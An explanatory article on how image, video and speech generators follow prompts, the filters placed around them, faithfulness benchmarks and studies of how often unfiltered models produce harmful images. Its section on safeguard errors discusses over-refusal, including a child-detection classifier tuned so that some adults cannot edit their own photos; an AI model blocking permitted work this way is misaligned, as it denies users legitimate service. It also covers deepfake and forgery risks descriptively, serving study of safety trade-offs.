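# Prompt faithfulness and harm avoidance in image, video and audio generators

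## What happens between a prompt and the finished image, video or voice?

Image, video and speech generators are AI systems that produce a picture, a clip or a recording from a written instruction, called a prompt. Early ones left out objects, miscounted them and garbled lettering. Current ones follow long, detailed prompts much more closely, and people use them heavily. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its image models produce 4 billion pictures a week. The ability to follow prompts closely also lets users make harmful content, such as a convincing fake nude of a colleague, so companies add checks around their generators.

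OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, uses the example of a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", in which either animal could have the scarf. Before the generator starts, a language model rewrites the prompt to put the scarf on the otter. It also makes both animals cute and friendly and asks for a heartwarming style, none of which the user mentioned. The guide says this step, called prompt rewriting, is meant to improve performance. Rewriting can also serve safety. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the default rewriting for DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image model that Microsoft retired in March 2026, steered requests away from public figures, studio characters and sexual or violent content.

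The system then checks both the request and the finished picture, as OpenAI describes in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a public document on the risks and safeguards of the version it released in September 2026. First, a language model compares the request with the company's rules and can refuse it. If the request goes through, a second model, the input filter, examines all the text and any uploaded pictures before they reach the generator. It assesses words and pictures together, which matters because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary sentence can combine to produce a malicious edit. After the generator runs, an output filter examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

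The picture of the cat and the otter passes all of these checks, and the service delivers it with C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record attached to the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks help later viewers establish where a picture came from, but they don't prevent anyone from making or sharing one. If the user now asks for a more realistic version, the service uses the first picture as an input.

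All of these checks are separate from the generator. Someone who downloads a model with open weights, meaning parameters the developer has published for anyone to run and modify, can run the generator without them.

### How the generator makes a picture

Most image generators of the past few years are diffusion models. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the method begins with a process of corruption that turns data into noise, and the model learns to run that process backwards. In training, a computer takes a real picture, adds a little random noise, then a little more, until nothing of the picture remains. In the standard version each step is

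x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

where x_{t−1} is the picture before the step, ε is fresh random noise, and β_t is a small number, fixed in advance, that sets how much noise goes in. A neural network receives the noisy picture and estimates the noise in it. Training shrinks the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. After millions of pictures the network is good enough at this to start from pure noise, subtract a little of what it estimates to be noise, and repeat until a clean picture is left. The starting noise is random, which is why the same prompt gives a different otter each time. Many recent systems use a close relative, flow matching, in which the network learns a path from noise to picture. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, a survey of the field, credits it with good pictures in fewer steps.

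The text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that steer the removal of noise at every step. If those numbers do not record that the scarf belongs to the otter, the generator can put it on the otter only by luck. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a current system whose encoder is a large model that handles both text and images. It accepts prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A second network removes the noise from a compressed version of the picture, 16 times smaller along each side, so a canvas of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128. A decoder then expands the result to full size. The Qwen team attributes the more precise instruction following of recent systems to encoders of this kind, because they have broader knowledge of language and the visual world than earlier encoders.

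A multimodal language model can make pictures in another way. Language models write by predicting each token from the tokens before it. Engineers can also divide images into tokens, each an entry in a fixed codebook of visual fragments, so that the model can produce a picture one fragment at a time. The probability of the whole picture is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, each given all the earlier ones. The model can use everything it has learned from text when it draws. Shirvani notes that working in sequence is slow at high resolution. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator that ChatGPT gained in March 2025 as a model of this type and contrasts it with DALL·E, a diffusion model.

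Some models now combine the two families. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes pure token-by-token models from two hybrids: a single network that predicts text in sequence but makes images by diffusion, and a language model that passes its internal representation of the prompt to a separate diffusion model. By September 2026, *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) described the single-network hybrid as widely used. OpenAI's cards for its 2026 image models do not name the architecture. The difference matters less for misuse than one might expect, because a strong language model now interprets the prompt in each of these designs.

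The user can also supply a reference image to edit or to copy a person or object from. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an open image model in which a vision network converts each reference image into the same kind of numbers as the prompt, so that words and picture steer the generator together. The system switches to editing when it receives at least one reference image and otherwise generates from scratch. *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (2025) describes how some diffusion systems derive the starting noise from the uploaded picture, so that traces of the original are present from the first step. Companies compete on how much of the original their systems preserve, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) presents better preservation of the subjects in reference photos as one of the main selling points.

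A generator can depict a president from words alone because the president's face appears many times in its training data. To depict a particular schoolteacher in Leeds, it needs a photograph of the teacher, but one is enough.

Video and speech generators share much of this machinery. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) traces leading image, audio and video generators to the same method of adding and removing noise. A video model must also keep faces, objects and movement consistent from frame to frame, and Shirvani lists long-range coherence and much higher computing costs among the remaining bottlenecks. A speech generator takes the words to be spoken and a voice to speak them in, and a short recording can serve the same purpose as the reference image. The checks also have to change. For Sora 2, which produced video with synchronised sound, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System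 Card* (2025) describes filters that scanned video frames, written descriptions of the scene and transcripts of the audio, which record the words but not whose voice spoke them.

### Where faithfulness and harm avoidance part

Prompt faithfulness is how completely an output contains what the prompt specifies: the objects, their number and attributes, the relations between them, any text, and the identity of anyone named or shown. In the example above, that means two animals of the right species, grey tabby fur, an embrace and one orange scarf. Harm avoidance is how well a service avoids delivering output that injures someone, whether the user, the person depicted or a stranger deceived by it.

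Following a prompt faithfully and avoiding harm usually require the same output. If a café owner asks for a sign saying that a cake contains peanuts, the generator should produce a legible sign that includes the word "peanuts", because leaving it out puts customers with a peanut allergy at risk.

Suppose a pupil uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks for a realistic picture of the classmate, in school uniform, taking money from a shop till. The request is clear and contains no obscene or violent words. A generator can include every detail, but the more accurately it does so, the more the picture harms the classmate. An older model that got the face wrong would have done less harm. Faithfulness concerns whether the output matches what the user asked for, and the person harmed here is the classmate, who takes no part in the exchange.

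The words of the prompt don't settle the matter either, because two friends making a student film could write the same sentence. The cases differ in whether the classmate agreed and what the pupil means to do with the picture, and a filter can't check either directly. OpenAI acknowledges this in the Sora 2 card, where it calls some forms of misuse "more contextual" and relies on user reports and human review to deal with them.

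### The kinds of misuse

Sexual deepfakes are synthetic or altered sexual images or videos of a real person, made without that person's consent. OpenAI warns that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes. A classifier that detects nudity cannot determine whether the person shown consented. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it gave the software a way to check consent. The service blocked videos of real people except users who had opted in through a feature that let others use their likeness, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice.

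Consent is irrelevant to sexual imagery of children, which most countries outlaw whether or not it is synthetic. Providers look for it with hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with lists of fingerprints of known abuse images, and with classifiers, which estimate whether an unfamiliar image belongs to the category. OpenAI applies both to uploads. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on any list, so detection depends on the classifier until somebody identifies the image and lists it. Some lists now cover AI-generated abuse material. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, points to such lists from NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation.

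Targeted harassment means pictures, clips or recordings made to humiliate, threaten or defame a particular person, such as the picture of the classmate at the till. Few figures on it have been published. The Images 2.5 card gives no separate result for "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" because it groups them with religious satire and attempts to get round the safeguards in a category called "other".

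Forgery covers false documents, faked news photographs, imitated voices and anything else that someone passes off as a genuine record. It can harm both the person it misrepresents and the person who believes it. Accurate lettering matters most here, because misspelt words give away a fake receipt. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the ability to follow detailed instructions and render text brought "both utility and risk".

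These kinds of harm overlap. For example, a sexual deepfake of a colleague is very often harassment as well. Companies also test their generators for other harms, such as extremist propaganda and instructions for making weapons. They often combine all these harms in one set of test prompts, so the overall unsafe rate (the share of outputs that a judge labels harmful) may be a poor measure of any single kind.

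### The two errors of a safeguard

A safeguard can fail by letting harmful output through or by blocking a request that the provider's rules allow, which is called over-refusal. OpenAI reported on both errors in the GPT-4o addendum and the Sora 2 card, using scores named "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse", where higher is better. Its cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give no figure for over-refusal.

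The errors are linked because a filter scores how likely material is to be harmful, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the service blocks it. The moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), for example, takes text or images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. A lower threshold blocks more harmful material but also more legitimate requests, and only a better classifier reduces both errors. For the GPT-4o generator, OpenAI built a classifier to tell whether an uploaded photograph showed a child, and deliberately tuned it to label doubtful cases "child". It recognised 97 percent of the photorealistic children in a test set but only 78 percent of the adults. To miss fewer children, the company accepted that some young-looking adults would be unable to edit their own photographs.

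Because harmful requests are rare, even a low rate of wrongly blocking harmless ones can affect many people. In an invented but plausible example, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the filter stops 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest. It then stops 950 harmful requests, lets 50 through, and blocks 19,980 harmless ones, about 21 for every harmful request it stops. A test set made up mostly of harmful prompts would hide this. It would also make missed harmful requests look more common than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI cautions that its results on deliberately difficult prompts do not represent how often such prompts arise in ordinary use.

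Two measures of the first error are also easy to confuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports both recall, the share of rule-breaking pictures that the filters catch, and the share of all pictures that end up safe. A generator that seldom produces anything harmful can deliver few harmful pictures even with a mediocre filter. OpenAI trained one mode of the model to work this way, answering a harmful request with a harmless version of the picture, a method called safe completion. The user gets an image, but not the one the prompt described, and this loss of faithfulness does not appear in a count of blocked requests.

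Providers judge both errors by their own rules. A company that permits sexual images of adults does not count them as harmful output, and a company that forbids all pictures of politicians does not count a blocked cartoon of a minister as over-refusal. Either company can report excellent scores on both measures even if its rules are bad.

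## How do generators learn to follow prompts, and how is that measured?

A few years ago, image generators usually failed at simple prompts such as "three red cups left of a blue book". SDXL, an open model that Stability AI released in 2023, produced the right number of objects for 39 percent of the counting prompts in GenEval, a standard test of prompt faithfulness. It put the objects in the right places for only 15 percent of the position prompts, according to a comparison in *DraCo* (2025). Kamath, Chang and colleagues found in *GenEval 2* (2025) that by 2025 human judges accepted 96.7 percent of the pictures that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also called Nano Banana, made for the same test. Several developments contributed to this improvement.

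### Making the words count

Early diffusion models often made a plausible picture with only a loose connection to the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed a remedy that most of the well-known generators then adopted. They train one network in two conditions. Usually it receives the noisy picture together with the description, but at random moments the training program swaps the description for an empty marker, so the network also learns to estimate noise without any prompt. During generation the program runs the network both ways at every step and combines the two estimates:

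ε̂ = ε(x_t, ∅) + s · [ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

Here x_t is the noisy picture, y is the prompt, ∅ is the empty marker and s is the guidance weight. The part in square brackets is how much the prompt changes the estimate. With s = 0 the generator ignores the prompt, and with s = 1 it uses the ordinary estimate. Above 1 it exaggerates the change and, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, moves away from what it would have drawn without a prompt. For example, if the estimate for one pixel is 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, a weight of 5 makes the estimate 1.0.

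*DiffuVST* (2023), which applies guidance to writing stories for sequences of pictures, describes it as trading variety for accuracy. The cups appear more reliably, but they look more alike from one attempt to the next. Guidance also can't add a distinction that the network hasn't learned. If the network responds in the same way to "red cups and a blue book" and "blue cups and a red book", the bracketed term has the same value for both, and a larger weight only amplifies the confusion.

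Much of that confusion came from the training data. Developers had collected pictures from the web with their accompanying text, and people who post a photograph of their kitchen rarely mention that there are three cups on the left. Betker and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), the paper behind DALL-E 3. They trained a separate model to write long, literal descriptions of the training pictures, then trained the generator on a mix of captions that was 95 percent machine-written. The words "three" and "left of" now appeared regularly beside pictures that showed what they meant. A generator trained on long captions does best with long prompts, which is one reason services automatically expand short ones.

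The text encoder was another weak point. Many generators relied on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP accepts 77 tokens and discards the rest, so the end of a long prompt never reaches the generator. Its training also does little to teach it grammar, because it can usually match a photograph of cups and a book to the right caption in a batch of unrelated ones just by recognizing the objects.

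Google's Imagen, announced in 2022, instead encoded prompts with a language model trained only on text. Its developers reported that enlarging this encoder improved the match between prompt and picture more than enlarging the image-generating network. Current encoders, such as the one in Qwen-Image-2.0, continue in this direction and accept prompts far longer than CLIP's limit of 77 tokens.

Even with a good text encoder, a generator works from a single finished prompt and has learned mostly from captioned pictures. In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, so one model handled both the conversation and the drawing. A user could ask for a diagram of something discussed ten messages earlier, or for the same picture with one change, such as a closed book instead of an open one. OpenAI also said the model could reliably include text in its images, which earlier generators were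 notoriously bad at.

### Reference photos and repeated edits

Reference images let users specify a face they couldn't describe in words, but early editing tools could also change a person's nose when asked to change the colour of their jacket. Over several rounds of edits, these small changes added up until the person looked like someone else.

OpenAI has advertised progress on this with each recent release. Its *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (December 2025), the Japanese announcement of an earlier version, promised that edits would change only the part the user named and would keep lighting, composition and people's appearance the same. OpenAI went further in September 2026, saying that Images 2.5 made people and other subjects from reference photos more recognisable in new settings and styles, and was more likely to preserve their distinctive features. It also said that the model was better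 at "editing only what you've asked for", that earlier changes were more likely to survive later ones, and that image quality did not degrade over a long series of edits. Users could also place a comment on the part of the picture they wanted to change.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November, promising more control over editing rounds and "keeping characters, products, and brand details consistent as you edit". It also added short animations and said generation was 50 percent faster.

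These are a vendor's claims, and the 2.5 announcement gives no scores to support them. They could be tested by using face-recognition software to compare the original photograph with the result after one, five and ten edits, and by separately measuring how much had changed outside the area the user wanted altered. The best-known tests of prompt faithfulness can't be used for this because they start from text alone.

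The direction of the claims is still believable, because companies have a commercial reason to pursue this ability. A shop that wants to show its handbag on twenty different backgrounds needs the bag to look the same each time. The same techniques will also keep a person's face consistent.

### Rewards and reasoning

The training described so far teaches generators to imitate real pictures, which is an imprecise way to teach counting. If a caption specifies three cups and the picture shows two, it may differ from the right picture in only a small part of the image, so the training error is small even though the user would call the result wrong.

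Developers therefore added a further training stage in which the generator makes whole pictures and is adjusted towards those that score highly. The scores can come from a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer. Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset from 2023, provides training data for such networks by recording users' choices between two pictures generated from the same prompt. These choices depend on more than faithfulness, and people may choose the prettier picture even when it has the wrong number of cups.

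Alternatively, the judge can check the picture against the prompt. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and reward, in this way. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, each picture i receives a reward r_i, and the program compares it with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

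Training then makes pictures with a positive A_i more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the generator makes eight pictures of the cups and two of them are correct. If a correct picture earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A_i is about +1.7 for each correct picture and about −0.6 for each wrong one. With this method, Liu and colleagues raised the GenEval score of a medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 63 to 95 percent, and its accuracy in rendering text from 59 to 92 percent.

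Gains that large are somewhat suspect because the reward and the test were of the same kind. A generator that trains against an automatic judge can also learn the judge's mistakes. Careful researchers at least keep the training and test prompts separate. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes a model that trained on 50,000 practice prompts for GenEval 2, the successor to GenEval, while the official 800 were kept for evaluation. This prevents the model from memorising the test prompts, but they still resemble the ones it trained on.

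The most recent advance is to let a model reason before it draws. Some prompts require the model to work out a result, such as 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. OpenAI's Images 2.0, released in April 2026, has a thinking mode that, according to OpenAI, adds reasoning, web search and the ability to produce several images from one prompt. Google's Nano Banana Pro also reasons before it generates, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. The model in *DraCo* plans by first drawing a small draft as a preview of the final picture.

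In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) measured how much reasoning about a prompt helps a generator follow it. They gave GPT-Image-2.5 a set of very hard prompts, first as written and then after GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, had reworked them. The share of prompts that it satisfied completely rose from 14.9 to 33.0 percent. On prompts that required a hidden calculation, like the one with the dice, the share rose from 6.5 to 55.8 percent, but on spatial and three-dimensional prompts it fell from 18.4 to 12.5 percent. A smaller model built specially for improving prompts brought almost no overall gain. Much of the image model's apparent inability to draw was therefore an inability to work out what to draw, which a strong language model can do in advance. More words don't seem to help with perspective.

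### Scoring the cups by hand

CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2021, was for a while the usual automatic measure of faithfulness. CLIP turns the picture into one list of numbers, v, and the prompt into another, t, and the score depends on the angle between them:

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(v, t), 0)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The factor 2.5 only stretches the range of scores, because the cosine for real pictures and captions is seldom near 1. Because a single list represents the whole scene, a picture of two red cups to the right of a blue book scores nearly as well as the picture the user wanted. The CLIP text encoder has the same weakness for the same reason. Hu and colleagues note that the measure does not correlate strongly with human judgement.

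Later methods break the prompt into parts. Suppose a prompt asks for three red cups to the left of a blue book, and the picture is right except that it shows only two cups. Kamath and colleagues count the objects, attributes, numbers and relations in a prompt as its "atoms", leaving out "a" and "and", so this prompt has six: *three*, *red*, *cups*, *left of*, *blue* and *book*.

TIFA, a method from 2023, uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions with known answers ("How many cups are there?", "What colour is the book?"). A second model then answers the questions based on the picture, and the score is the share of answers that are correct. With one question for each atom, the picture of two cups gets 5 out of 6, or 0.83. DPG-Bench applies the question method to paragraph-length prompts, as *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) describes.

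GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector instead of questions. The detector draws a box round each object it recognises, software counts the boxes and compares their coordinates to work out the objects' relative positions, and CLIP judges each object's colour. Any error fails the picture. The original test has 553 prompts in six categories, none of which combines a count with a position. If the same procedure is applied to the cups, the score is 0 because the detector finds two boxes instead of three.

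VQAScore, from 2024, uses a single question. A model is given the image and a question such as "Does this image show three red cups left of a blue book?", and the score is the probability it assigns to the answer "Yes". The score is quick to compute but hard to interpret. For example, an image with only two cups might score 0.3 or 0.6, depending on how sensitive the model is to the number of cups.

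Kamath and colleagues combine the last two ideas in Soft-TIFA, which uses the probability of the right answer for each atom. Suppose the judge gives 0.10 for *three* and 0.98, 0.99, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 for the other five atoms. The ordinary average is 0.83, much like TIFA's result. The geometric average, the sixth root of the product, is 0.67, because one very low value lowers it more. In their comparison with human verdicts, the geometric version distinguished right from wrong pictures better than VQAScore or TIFA, but only by two or three points on a scale where 100 is perfect.

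Whether 0.83 or 0 is the fairer mark depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs the partial score, but 0 is fairer for a user who needed three cups, because the picture is still wrong.

Generators appear much less capable when scored on whole prompts than on individual atoms. On GenEval 2, human judges found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4 percent of the atoms right but only 31.0 percent of the whole prompts. A gap is expected because a prompt counts as right only if all its atoms are right. If each of the six atoms in the cups prompt independently has an 84.4 percent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.844 to the sixth power, or about 36 percent. Counts and positions are harder than colours, so the true figure for this prompt is probably lower.

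By the same arithmetic, a 36 percent chance on each attempt gives a 97 percent chance of at least one correct picture in eight attempts. Developers use this by generating many candidates and having an automatic scorer pick one, and users can run the same prompt again.

### Worn-out tests and current standings

GenEval has become less useful for comparing new models, for two reasons. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements of images from eight models. By those judgements, four of the newest models scored 94.8 percent or more with expanded prompts, which leaves almost no room to tell better models apart. The automatic scorer has also become unreliable. When the test was new, its verdicts matched people's on 83 percent of pictures. Its overall score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, was still within about two points of the human score, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image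 without expanded prompts, it was 75.4 percent, compared with 93.1 percent from people.

The detector was trained on an older collection of everyday photographs, in which dining tables mostly appear from above with chairs around them, and it mistook a newer model's dining table for a bench. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller check: of 227 images that GenEval's software had failed, GPT-5.5 judged 190 correct. A difference of two or three points on GenEval, which many papers have presented as progress, is therefore smaller than the benchmark's measurement error.

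Models are starting to score well on newer tests too. Hu and colleagues cite a score of 74.6 percent for GPT-Image-2 on GenExam, a 2025 set of prompts from academic subjects. Their own test, GenOlympiad, from October 2026, has 801 prompts chosen to be hard for models. One calls for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. To mark such a picture, software draws a line along the needle and an outline round the sun, then calculates whether they meet. On questions that needed these added lines, the automatic judge agreed with people 91.5 percent of the time when it used them and 68.4 percent when it used the picture alone.

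The strict score in the table is the percentage of prompts for which a model met every requirement, and the relaxed score gives partial credit for meeting some of them.

| System | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 5.2 | 14.9 |
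| FLUX.2 dev (open weights) | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5 | 56.1 |

OpenAI's strict score has nearly tripled since its first model in the series, with text improving much faster than knowledge of the world. GPT-6 Astra, in the last row, is a language model that wrote a small program to draw each picture. It beat every dedicated generator on exactness but produced less attractive images. Hu and colleagues selected prompts on which strong models fail, so the low scores do not mean that current generators are bad at ordinary requests. The open models' scores may also be slightly too high, because the scoring leaves out pictures that the judge can't analyse, and weaker models produce more of those.

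Public voting ranks the models differently. In arenas, visitors choose between two pictures made from the same prompt, without seeing the models' names. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-image-2* reported that the model took first place on every Image Arena board within hours of its launch, leading by 242 points in generation from text. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 80 percent of comparisons with the runner-up. Nano Banana Pro, the most exact dedicated generator in the table, ranked only near the middle in the three arenas that Hu and colleagues examined. However, the models that people preferred generally also scored well on Hu and colleagues' test.

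The arena rankings change weekly. ByteDance's newer Seedream 5.5 entered the image board in eleventh place at the end of November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese digest of the rankings. The digest also cautions that the votes reflect preference, not absolute ability.

All of these measures reward a generator for following the prompt, whether or not it should. For the picture of the classmate at the till, a question-based test would check for the uniform, the money and the classmate's hand, and a convincing fake would get full marks. A refusal would get zero, the same as a failure to draw. Test designers mostly avoid the problem by choosing harmless prompts, so a high score on cups and dice doesn't show how a service would handle the classmate prompt. Training has the same gap when the reward depends only on how well the picture matches the prompt, and developers would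 have to add consent as a separate factor.

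## Does following prompts better make harmful output more common?

A harmful picture reaches a user only if someone asks for it, the service accepts the request, the generator draws what the prompt describes and the output filter misses the result. The number delivered is therefore a product:

harmful outputs delivered = attempts × share accepted × share rendered as asked × share missed by the output filter

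A generator that follows prompts more faithfully renders a larger share of accepted harmful requests as asked. In a hypothetical example, people make 10,000 harmful requests and the service accepts half of them. An older generator renders 20 percent of those as asked, and the filter misses 10 percent of the harmful pictures, so the service delivers 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 100 of them. With the same safeguards, a newer generator that renders 95 percent as asked would raise the total to 475. To get back to 100, the company would have to raise the filter's catch rate from 90 percent to about 97.9 percent.

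Users can also try again. With the older generator, each accepted attempt has a 2 percent chance of producing a harmful picture that gets past the filter, so ten accepted attempts give about an 18 percent chance of at least one. With the newer generator, those chances are 9.5 percent and about 63 percent. These estimates assume the attempts are independent, so they overstate the risk if the filter catches the same kind of picture every time.

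The factors also affect one another. A classifier can recognise a clear picture of a wound more easily than a red smear, so better rendering may lower the share of harmful images it misses. For forged receipts, better rendering may raise that share, because a better forgery looks more like an ordinary receipt. People may also make more attempts once they hear that a generator works. Tests with a fixed set of prompts can't measure whether they do, and most of these tests concentrate on rendering.

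### Failures that counted as safe

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models with all external safeguards switched off. Two were diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version. The other five, Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U, were multimodal language models. The researchers gathered 1,184 prompts likely to produce sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political images, 500 of them from the anonymous message board 4chan. Each model made ten pictures per prompt, and OpenAI's moderation model labelled all 82,880. In a check on 400 pictures, its labels matched human labels 89.2 percent of the time.

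The diffusion models produced unsafe pictures less often than the multimodal models on all five sets of prompts. On a set of long, detailed prompts, 28.0 percent of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20.0 percent of those from Turbo were unsafe, compared with 61.3 percent for Janus Pro. TokenFlow had the lowest rate of the five multimodal models, 30.0 percent. But this set has only 30 prompts, or 300 pictures per model, and the gap between TokenFlow and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is six pictures.

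Leng and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models often produced damaged pictures, with black patches, illegible scraps of text or just the words of the prompt written out. To find out why, they took 50 of the 4chan posts, chosen for their complicated language, and wrote a harmless version of each by replacing the offensive words. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures 80.0 percent of the time for the original posts and 75.5 percent for the harmless versions. For Turbo, the figures were 66.0 and 66.5 percent. None of the multimodal models exceeded 5.5 percent on either set. Since the harmless prompts led to about as many damaged pictures, the offensive words were not the main cause.

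The moderation model labelled 99.4 percent of the damaged pictures from the offensive posts safe. So a model that damages 80 percent of its pictures can hardly have an unsafe rate above 20 percent, even if every intact picture is unsafe. This is why Leng and colleagues attribute the multimodal models' higher unsafe rates to better comprehension rather than weaker safety training.

The supplement to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* allows a rough check of whether damaged pictures explain the differences in unsafe rates. With an output filter on, the unsafe rate on the 4chan prompts was 2.7 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14.4 percent for Bagel and 14.7 percent for Janus. If only a fifth of the Stable Diffusion pictures were intact, the rate among those was about 13.5 percent, close to the other two. The same correction puts Turbo at only about 4 percent, and VILA-U, at 36.9 percent,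 is far above them all. The correction is probably too large, because the 50 posts were harder to understand than most. Damaged pictures may explain much of the gap for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but they don't explain the whole ranking.

The researchers also translated the 30 long prompts into Chinese. Both diffusion models then had an unsafe rate of zero, because their pictures were damaged or unrelated to the request. VILA-U still reached 24.3 percent and Janus 18.3 percent. The diffusion models are the clearest case of a model being safe because it can't process the prompt, and they would have been equally useless for harmless requests in Chinese.

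Training data could account for some of these differences. The two diffusion models come from one family, while the others were trained on different collections of pictures and text. Bagel comes from ByteDance and Janus from DeepSeek, both Chinese companies, so their training data probably included more Chinese. The ranking also depends partly on which classifier is used. With a second classifier, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had a rate of 38.3 percent on the long prompts, higher than Janus at 31.3 percent. That classifier agreed with people on 73.5 percent of pictures, less often than the first did.

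Leng and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that the language side of a multimodal model makes a toxic prompt more toxic before generating the image. They asked three of the models to rephrase the long prompts and scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. Average toxicity fell from 0.368 to 0.117 for Janus Pro, the model with the highest unsafe rate on those prompts.

If Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large looked safe only because it couldn't follow 4chan slang, it should look much less safe on prompts that describe a scene directly. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides a test of this. The researchers ran five open models without filters and had people judge 1,500 pictures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced violent images for 98 percent of the gore prompts, the highest rate of the five.

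Their results also suggest that whether a newer generator produces more harmful images depends on the model and the kind of harm. On prompts about self-harm, the rate was 22 percent for SDXL, the 2023 model that is poor at counting. For two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, it was 58 and 60 percent. On sexual prompts, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had similar rates, 32 and 36 percent, while FLUX.1-dev had the highest of the five models, 66 percent. The other two were community models, which volunteers had made by retraining SDXL and the still older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and advertised as able to make explicit images. Their rates were 50 and 54 percent. Each rate is based on only 50 pictures, so small differences between the models mean little.

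Better comprehension of prompts may also make fakes harder to spot once they reach users. Leng and colleagues tested four detectors of synthetic images on 14,000 pictures made from harmless prompts. The detectors generally did worse on pictures from the multimodal models than on those from the diffusion models. One recognised more than 81 percent of the diffusion pictures as synthetic but only 47.8 percent of those from Janus. Most of this gap came from the detectors' training. When the researchers retrained one detector from scratch on pictures from all seven models, it scored above 90 percent on each model's pictures.

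Longer prompts lowered the detector's accuracy again, but only on pictures from the multimodal models. Its accuracy on TokenFlow's pictures fell from 93.4 to 79.9 percent as the prompts gained detail, while its accuracy on Turbo's stayed near 99.7 percent. A model that can use the extra detail apparently makes more convincing pictures. However, the detector was trained on pictures made from short captions, so it might improve if trained on pictures made from longer ones.

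### Newer models and what they learned from

The comparison by Leng and colleagues covers models of roughly the same period. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 to measure change over time. According to an automatic classifier, the unsafe rate rose by about six percentage points a year. The trend is uneven, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between release date and unsafe rate. Hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, whose FLUX models are among the 17.

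Newer models follow prompts better, but they also differ in training data, size and their makers' rules. To isolate the effect of training data, the researchers trained the same model repeatedly on about eight million synthetic pictures, varying only the share of unsafe ones. They then tested each version on 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts, which were written to obtain harmful output. All figures in the table are percentages.

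| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe output, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 28.2 | 1.0 |
| 9.6 | 26.4 | 29.2 | 0.5 |

The share of unsafe training pictures clearly affects the output, though the effect levels off. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but the same pattern. Chance also has some influence. When the researchers retrained the version without unsafe pictures from different random starting points, its rate ranged from 11.4 to 20.1 percent. Averaged over 25 measurements, its rate was still lower than the 1.2 percent version's, at 17.7 against 21.8 percent.

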